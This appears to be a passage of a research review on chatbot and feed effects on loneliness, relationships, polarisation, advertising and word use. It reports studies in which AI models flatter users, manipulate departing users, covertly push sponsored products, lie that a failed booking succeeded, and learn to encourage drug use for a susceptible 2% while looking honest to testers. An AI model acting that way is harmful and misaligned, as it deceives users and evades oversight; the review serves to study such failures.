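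The human alternative also differed, because Li's students were texting someone at their own university, whereas a stranger in a single session can offer only a conversation. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the pairs had also met briefly in person before they started. A third of them exchanged contact details. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with the beginning of a possible friendship, which is a fair comparison for a new student deciding how to spend an evening. It does not show that a human's messages would work better than identical ones from a machine. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats, but Li told Hepburn that the team had built in a memory.

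Sam scored as more empathetic than the human partners in an analysis of about 2,000 daily conversations, so the chatbot did not fail for lack of sympathy. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that looking after someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely. The trial did not test this explanation. If it is right, improving a chatbot's replies will not fully solve the problem, because the user still has nobody to look after.

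### Heavy users and longer periods

Fang and colleagues' best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

Even some comparisons between randomly assigned groups are hard to interpret. People who used a voice version were slightly less lonely than people who typed, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the voice versions also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the more expressive one and just over four with text. Because voice changed the time spent, adjusting for that time can distort the estimate of voice's effect on loneliness.

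These trials also show little sign that people quickly get hooked. In a follow-up survey four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of respondents in the Replika group said they had kept chatting, while 62% in the word-game group said they had kept playing. When Li's team left the chat rooms open for an extra week, 14% of students went back to Sam, compared with 33% of the human pairs. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group after one and two weeks, though not after three. This counts against the idea that a companion satisfies people's desire for contact, but it does not show that they went out and saw anyone.

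But most of these people had not sought out an AI companion, and 72% of those in Fang's trial had never used one. Someone who downloads a companion app after a divorce and talks to it for three hours a night may respond very differently. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. This is a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people, and their social health scores did not follow the same pattern. People with few other contacts might also benefit more. Dunn suggests that a companion could be valuable to isolated older adults, who have fewer chances to meet people than students.

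A month is also too short to observe how friendships decline. Someone who skips a weekly call to a friend for four weeks will probably still have the friend, but after five years they may not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunn and Dunigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. People who increased their use of chatbots tended to be lonelier later, but loneliness also predicted later chatbot use to a similar degree. Folk told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop, but cautioned that other changes in people's lives could explain both.

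### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect a friendship when the user feels no attachment to the chatbot, simply by advising them about the friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of text:

- In 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people who had answered the same requests.
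- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, although Reddit users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong.
- In 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Overall, they report that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The three results are not equally good evidence of flattery. For the Reddit posts, the researchers told the models to output only one of two verdicts, according to the fuller methods in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so a model that guessed at random would have scored 50%. The result shows that the models were bad at recognising what Reddit users condemn. To show that the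 models favour the writer, the researchers would also have needed posts where Reddit users thought the writer was in the right.

The advice requests are better evidence because they include human answers, though these came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments. Such advisers have no loyalty to the person asking and may be blunter than a friend. If people ask a chatbot instead of a loyal friend, the advice they get may be less one-sided. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current models.

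### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated how right they felt they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing their behaviour.

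| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got the flattering reply with people who got the critical one. In the live chat, willingness to repair differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is the smallest but the most relevant, because participants knew the other person and had their own view of what had happened. The second experiment, which was not in the 2025 preprint, repeated the main result with new participants. It is not an independent replication, because the same team ran it with the same conflicts.

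Giving the reply a machine-like tone or labelling it as AI-written did not reduce the effect. People trusted a reply less when they thought AI had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. In the field experiment on basic income, people who recognised an open attempt to persuade them also changed their minds.

The difference between the flattering and critical chatbots does not measure how much harm flattery does, because no group received balanced advice. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so that condition is realistic. But few commercial chatbots condemn their users by default, and some of the difference may have arisen because the criticism made people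 feel guiltier. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral version is hard to make, because people often took neutral replies as support.

Being more willing to apologise is not always better, either. Reddit users had judged the person in the imagined conflicts to be at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that told them they did would have given them bad advice.

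People nevertheless preferred the flattering advice. They rated it 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more, and some called it "objective" or "fair". In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot for similar questions. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so they have a reason to keep the flattery.

### The person who is not in the conversation

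Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by leaving out the other person in a conflict. The flattering replies were less likely than the critical ones to mention that person or consider their point of view. Suppose Priya tells a chatbot that she left her brother's birthday dinner early because she was tired. A flattering reply might praise her for looking after herself. Another might agree that she needed the rest but add that her brother, who had cooked all day, may have thought she was bored, which gives her a reason to call him.

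This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from an exploratory analysis. The replies also differed in verdict, and a reply that calls someone wrong will naturally say more about the person they wronged. A direct test would keep the verdict the same and vary only whether the reply describes the other side. If the explanation is right, a chatbot could stay supportive and still do less damage by asking what the other person might say.

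The experiments measured what people intended to do and the messages they wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault in these messages, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones. The researchers did not check whether anyone in the live chat went on to apologise, or whether the effect lasted until they next saw the other person.

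Small effects can compound when both people in a quarrel ask for advice. Suppose each has an even chance of making the first move. The chance that neither does is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If flattering advice lowers each person's chance by 10%, to 45%, the chance that neither moves rises to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. If it lowers each person's chance by 28%, to 36%, the chance that neither moves rises to about 41%. Ratings on a questionnaire are not probabilities, so these numbers only illustrate why the effect on a relationship can be larger than the effect on either person.

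If only one person in a quarrel uses a chatbot, the other may wait for an apology without knowing why it never comes. None of these trials questioned the other person. Kirk and colleagues recorded how lonely their participants felt, but not whether their spouses felt neglected, and Cheng and colleagues heard only the user's side of each quarrel. A trial could recruit couples or pairs of friends, give the chatbot to one person in each pair, and ask the other how the relationship was going.

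## Tests of what rewards for attention produce

In the trials of companions and advice, researchers decided how warm or flattering each chatbot would be. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval or return visits may end up with a warm, flattering one without deciding to. Researchers have looked for such side effects in social media feeds, language models and companion apps, and found behaviour in all three that users don't want. However, the most alarming results come from simulated users, and the feeds changed real people's attitudes only slightly.

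### How a score goes wrong

A company can't observe directly whether an evening with its product was worthwhile. It therefore scores something it can count, such as replies, likes or return visits, which researchers call a proxy. The trouble develops in four steps:

1. The company picks a proxy that usually rises when people get something they value.
2. The system selects or writes many posts or replies, and an algorithm makes the kinds that score well more common.
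3. Some of these score well because people value them, so users gain too.
4. Others score well because they make people angry, guilty or curious. They become more common just as quickly, because the score is the same.

Suppose a feed has room for one more post. Of every 100 people who see a friend's news, 10 reply and 80 are glad they saw it. For a recipe, 4 reply and 50 are glad. For an insult aimed at the other political party, 15 reply and 30 are glad. Replies are of some use as a proxy for what people are glad to see, since ranking by them correctly puts the friend's news above the recipe, but that ranking also puts the insult first, even though the fewest people were glad to see it.

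Training has many more ways to raise a language model's score than a feed's, because the model writes its own text and can write something different for each user. A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, although people may learn to write what it promotes.

### What Twitter's users wanted to see

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the resulting feeds with what users said they wanted. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 Americans, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts those people followed. Each person then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

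The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD). Users still wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, at least, the feed that held people's attention longer was not the one they said they preferred.

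Ranking by stated preference had the side effect of leaving out tweets from the other side. The researchers took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because of that omission. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the opposing one. With a larger stock of tweets, it might have included more civil ones from opponents.

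### Changing the feed

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Other experiments measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party's supporters, after people had used an altered feed for days or months. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate their feelings towards each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a new title) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. An LLM scored political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs further down some people's feeds and added more such posts to other people's.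 People who saw fewer of these posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, but not that engagement ranking put those posts in their feeds. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

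In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either X's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

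X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching back to the chronological feed. This may explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. But the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may respond differently from other users. X's algorithm may also serve aims besides engagement, so the conservative shift may not be a side effect of optimizing for engagement.

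The longest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested ways to improve feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 Americans saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from a range of reliable outlets.

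| Experiment | Length of change | Feelings between parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder, towards the other party | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | No significant change | Engagement up 0.14 SD with the algorithm switched on |
| Stray and colleagues | Six months | Polarisation down 0.027 SD | Up 19 seconds a day on X, down 22 on Facebook and 12 on Reddit |

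The alternatives had a very small effect on polarisation: 0.027 SD, enough to move the average person past about one more person in every hundred. Participants' trust in other people, the result most relevant to coordination, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

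The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also changed what a few thousand people read without giving anyone a reason to post differently, so a platform that changed its ranking for everyone might have a larger effect. The extra time people spent on X suggests that a company doesn't always have to give up attention to make its feed less hostile.

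### Where flattery comes from

Developers train most chatbots partly on ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators rate replies and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds they rate highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies, by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, which found that language models tend to confirm their users' beliefs. Both offered some evidence that training on ratings contributes to this sycophancy. It is unclear how much of it comes from ratings and how much from the text developers first train the models on.

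The explanation fits the trials by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred flattering advice. Williams and colleagues add that people often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and may not know what the chatbot did.

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so training can favour only what works on annotators in general. Training on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings removes this protection, because the conversation reveals a good deal about the person giving the rating. The practice became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

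### Picking out the susceptible

Before that episode, Williams and colleagues had used a simulation to test training on users' ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model, and they gave its replies a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and then ran another round.

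Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when all simulated users rewarded it. In conversations resembling therapy, the model began to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to say it had booked the ticket. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

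The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2%, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. If 98 of every 100 users reward honest advice and two reward encouragement, a model that is always honest gets 98 thumbs up, and one that always encourages gets two. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets all 100. The gain is small, but the score includes no penalty for treating the groups differently. An outside tester who sampled ordinary conversations would probably see only the honest advice.

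Two obvious remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking people out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change.

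### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models for winning over an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. In each round, a model wrote two versions, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini each commented and picked one. The model then trained on the more popular version. In the method shown below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

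The researchers had told the models to remain truthful. They used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content before and after training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
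| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The last columns give the share of messages in which GPT-4o detected misrepresentation or disinformation. El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, two training methods and five kinds of harm.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs one trained model's gain with another's harm. In the election results, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen, trained by a different method. The table's figures for the same model and training method mostly point the same way, but they are less dramatic.

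Many of the errors were also minor. One pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Perhaps the audience liked specific details and the models supplied some that were wrong. That would resemble the persuasion experiments, in which chatbots that made many claims also made more false ones, although the falsehoods themselves didn't persuade.

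The researchers checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests that simulated customers are a fair guide to which pitch people prefer, but it doesn't show that people preferred the trained model's pitches because of false claims.

### "Before you go"

Many companion chatbots on the market resemble the one that says it will miss a departing user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

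PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a company with a legal duty to benefit the public, gave none. But people often leave without saying goodbye. In two sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in only 11.5% of those with Flourish and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the five companion apps behave similarly, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would end with a manipulative reply.

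The five apps all sell subscriptions or extras, and three also carry advertising, so they earn more when people keep using them. But the audit can't show that training for engagement produced these replies. The companies might have asked for clingy characters, or the models might have imitated romantic fiction. The rates also don't follow revenue closely, since Chai carries advertising but had the lowest rate of the five.

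A separate experiment tested whether the replies keep people in the conversation. After 15 minutes with an AI companion, 1,161 Americans sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. On average, those who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt, pressure and pretending to grab the person's arm also kept people longer, but none worked as well as hinting that there was more to say.

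Participants' ratings suggested that they stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and many who wrote back did so to be polite. In a sample of 250 people who replied to a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. The delays were short, and the experiment did not track whether people came back the next day.

### How chatbots earn money

OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT through subscriptions and advertising. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also says that it tracks whether users return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe.

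Return visits are also a proxy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots left people wanting more AI companionship even as their advantage in enjoyment over less warm chatbots shrank. A company that keeps whichever version brings more people back is selecting for return visits, even if it doesn't train the model on them.

dig.watch's *OpenAI outlines advertising plans for ChatGPT access* reports that OpenAI later planned to show advertisements to people using the free version of ChatGPT and Go, its cheap subscription, but not to those on more expensive plans. The company promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers and never let them influence those answers. According to CMOtech, it also repeated that it does not optimise for the time people spend using ChatGPT.

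On 26 March 2026, OpenAI reported that its American advertising pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust. In May it announced pilots in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It has since begun to let businesses buy advertisements themselves and has said it will explore "more native ways" for them to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. That phrase could cover anything from clickable product displays to advertisements that look like ordinary replies.

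How a company earns money affects its incentive to prolong conversations. The company pays for the computing power behind each reply, so a flat-fee subscriber who leaves satisfied after two questions is more profitable than one who chats all night. With advertising, a longer visit can bring in more revenue. Keeping advertisements out of the answers protects the advice, but the company still has a reason to prolong the conversation.

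### Advertising inside the answer

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens without that separation. In two experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose one to receive from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

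| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

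People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference alone. Instructing the chatbot to persuade caused the large effect, and the warning and labels did not significantly reduce it. Since the search engine had no sales pitch, the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a good written advertisement or a bookseller.

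It also found little harm to the buyers. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their choice about as often as everyone else. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in the search group. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, but real advertisers may pay most to promote whatever earns them most.

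Wu, Liu and colleagues tested such a conflict in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that most of the 23 models they studied recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when instructions gently encouraged it. The second paper repeated part of their work on 12 models. It found that a short request from the user, such as asking for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

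That defence works only if the user suspects something. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers that didn't disclose them. A company that relied on user ratings to decide whether to disclose advertisements could therefore end up not disclosing them.

### Subscriptions, reputation and simulated users

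Defenders of the industry can reply that people don't keep paying for a product that annoys or deceives them. A company that relies on subscriptions has reason to care about whether users renew next year as well as how long they use the product tonight, and a scandal may cost it more than a few extra minutes of use bring in.

De Freitas and colleagues tested part of this reply by showing 1,137 Americans a companion chatbot's response to a goodbye and asking how they would react. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a plea not to leave, and 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user. The hint about "one more thing", which had kept people longest in the earlier experiment, produced an average of 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but didn't hold it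 against the company.

Concern for reputation may therefore discourage clumsy manipulation but not the most effective kind. But these were reactions to an imaginary app, and users who encounter the same trick every night might tire of it. Subscriptions don't fully protect users either, because people may renew out of attachment. Replika had no advertising at the time of the audit, yet nearly a third of its replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative.

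The other main objection is that simulated users exaggerate. A model playing a gullible patient may reward encouragement to take drugs far more readily than a real patient would. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent most people, but answer that a small minority is enough to produce the behavior, since the model learned to identify susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total. That is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward such replies or whether a company would notice.

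Both simulations used small models and simple training methods, so they may also understate what a stronger system would learn. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten turns because they expected subtler manipulation there. The training was unstable, and it produced little more harm than training on short conversations had. Better methods could solve that problem. Developers checking their own products would then have to compare how a chatbot treats different kinds of user, because a model that misbehaves with 2% of users can look almost perfect on average.

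## AI's traces in speech, writing and job applications

In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, people who had just used a chatbot repeated slightly more of its words to an interviewer. If this also happens in ordinary life, it should show up in recordings and archives made after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but nobody assigned people at random to use ChatGPT, so researchers have to estimate how people would have talked and written without it.

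### Did ChatGPT change how people talk?

For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected 740,249 hours of speech from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. They transcribed all of it themselves because YouTube's transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" in 2020, which probably came from a software change.

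To find the words ChatGPT favours, they asked four GPT models to polish or clarify texts that people had written before its release. They then scored each word by comparing the originals with the edited versions:

score = ln(odds that an edited text contains the word ÷ odds that an original contains it)

"Delve" had the highest score. Its odds of appearing were more than 300 times higher in scientific abstracts edited by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than in the originals, though only about 40 times higher with the later GPT-4o. A 300-fold increase in odds would, for example, take a word from one in every 101 originals to three in every four edited versions. Other words with high scores included "underscore", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

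The researchers then estimated how common each word would have become without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of about 100 words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They set the weights so that the mix tracked the word's popularity before the release. Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of talks before the release, and two comparison words appeared in 0.8% and 1.2%. An equal mix of the two matches it. If the comparison words later rise to 0.9% and 1.3%, the mix averages 1.1%, which is the estimate for the word without ChatGPT. If the word actually appears in 1.6% of talks, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is 0.5 percentage points.

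Many of the 20 words that ChatGPT favours most, including "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous", became about 25% to 50% more common per year in academic talks, relative to their synthetic controls (predictions based on comparison words). Others of the 20 did not change significantly, and none fell significantly. Yakura and colleagues checked the result for "delve" by running the same procedure on the comparison words. "Delve" departed from its prediction about as clearly as this test can show (p = 0.01). The departure was also larger with the starting date set at ChatGPT's release than with earlier dates.

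Academic speakers often read from a script, and ChatGPT may have written part of it. The podcasts are better evidence of spontaneous speech because Yakura and colleagues kept only those in which at least two people took turns talking. "Delve" rose significantly in podcasts on science and technology, on business and on education, but not in those on religion or sport. The three increases were only just statistically significant, and a host can still read out prepared questions. The data end in May 2024.

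Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, took more care to exclude scripted speech. They chose 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology, and listened to a sample episode of each to confirm that people were speaking freely. They then compared equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in all. Twenty words that LLMs are known to use unusually often became about 23% more common on average. Synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

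The results for single words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. "Delve" rose by 47%, but this was not statistically significant because people said it only about 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 times in the later ones. "Align" rose too, perhaps because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values. The mix of speakers also changed, with Lex Fridman's podcast supplying about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards.

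Neither team can fully rule out that these words became fashionable for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. A synthetic control accounts for a word that was already spreading steadily, but not for one whose spread happened to speed up in late 2022. The comparison with synonyms shows that formal words did not all become more popular, but a few could have risen anyway. Anderson and colleagues note that many of these words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, which may have amplified the trend instead of starting it. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that some people's speech has moved slightly towards ChatGPT's vocabulary, but weaker evidence of how much of that shift ChatGPT caused.

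### How much text is written with AI?

Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 89%, mainly because they count different things. Most rely on a detector, a program trained to recognise statistical differences between human and AI text.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English webpages collected in July 2026, and it flagged 10% of them. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the detector flagged over a third. But the Pew Research Center, where the researchers work, says in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of webpages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

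Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same web archive and detector, plus a second detector for English pages, and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. One likely reason their estimate is higher is that they corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Suppose 20 pages in 100 contain AI text, and a detector catches 72% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 14.4 + 1.6 = 16 pages, which is too few. They estimated these error rates from texts of known origin and from pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. Language does not explain the gap, because they included pages in other languages, which contain less AI text than English ones.

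They also found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites. Readers who mostly visit large sites therefore probably see a smaller share of AI text than the overall figure.

More than 40% of long LinkedIn posts may be AI-generated, according to an estimate cited by Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. They ran an AI detector on 995,629 posts and compared each author's posts with one another. A post that scored 0.1 higher for AI use, on a scale from 0 to 1, got about 1.5% more reactions and comments. Nearly all of this difference was associated with other features of the posts, mainly greater length and fewer links, but it still gives people who write for attention a small reason to use AI.

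*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses word counts instead of a detector to estimate that at least 89% of full biomedical papers in December 2025 had AI help. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts that month, compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, of abstracts must have had AI help. Almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from a large set of such words, so the same calculation for the whole set gives a minimum close to the true share.

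This means that nine papers in ten had AI help somewhere, possibly with only one paragraph. Among random 255-word passages, an estimated 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections had AI help. The calculation also assumes that scientists' own vocabulary followed its earlier trend. If people have started using words typical of ChatGPT unaided, as the speech studies suggest, some of the papers counted had no AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small compared with direct editing, and cite a survey in which over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing in mid-2025.

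### Where the favourite words come from

Training on human ratings, which also contributes to flattery, seems to be part of the reason models overuse certain words. Meta publishes versions of its Llama 3.2 model from before and after this training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had both versions continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51 times in the later version's, while "underscore" rose from 4 to 125.

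The later version had also received other training, such as practice in following instructions. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer the words. They recruited 400 people, nearly all in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many more of the favoured words, and they picked that one 52.4% of the time. The preference is tiny, but training can turn such a preference into a strong habit if it shows up across enough comparisons. The experiment is not conclusive, because the researchers excluded almost half of the participants for failing checks, and the abstracts in a pair could differ in other ways.

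*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y", but does not compare models from before and after the training. Bestvater and colleagues found that this construction nearly tripled on webpages published since ChatGPT's release, from 0.9 to 2.4 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. More than half of that rise came in the first six months, when few such pages were available to sample, so the early figure may be unreliable.

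### Borrowed words and lost distinctions

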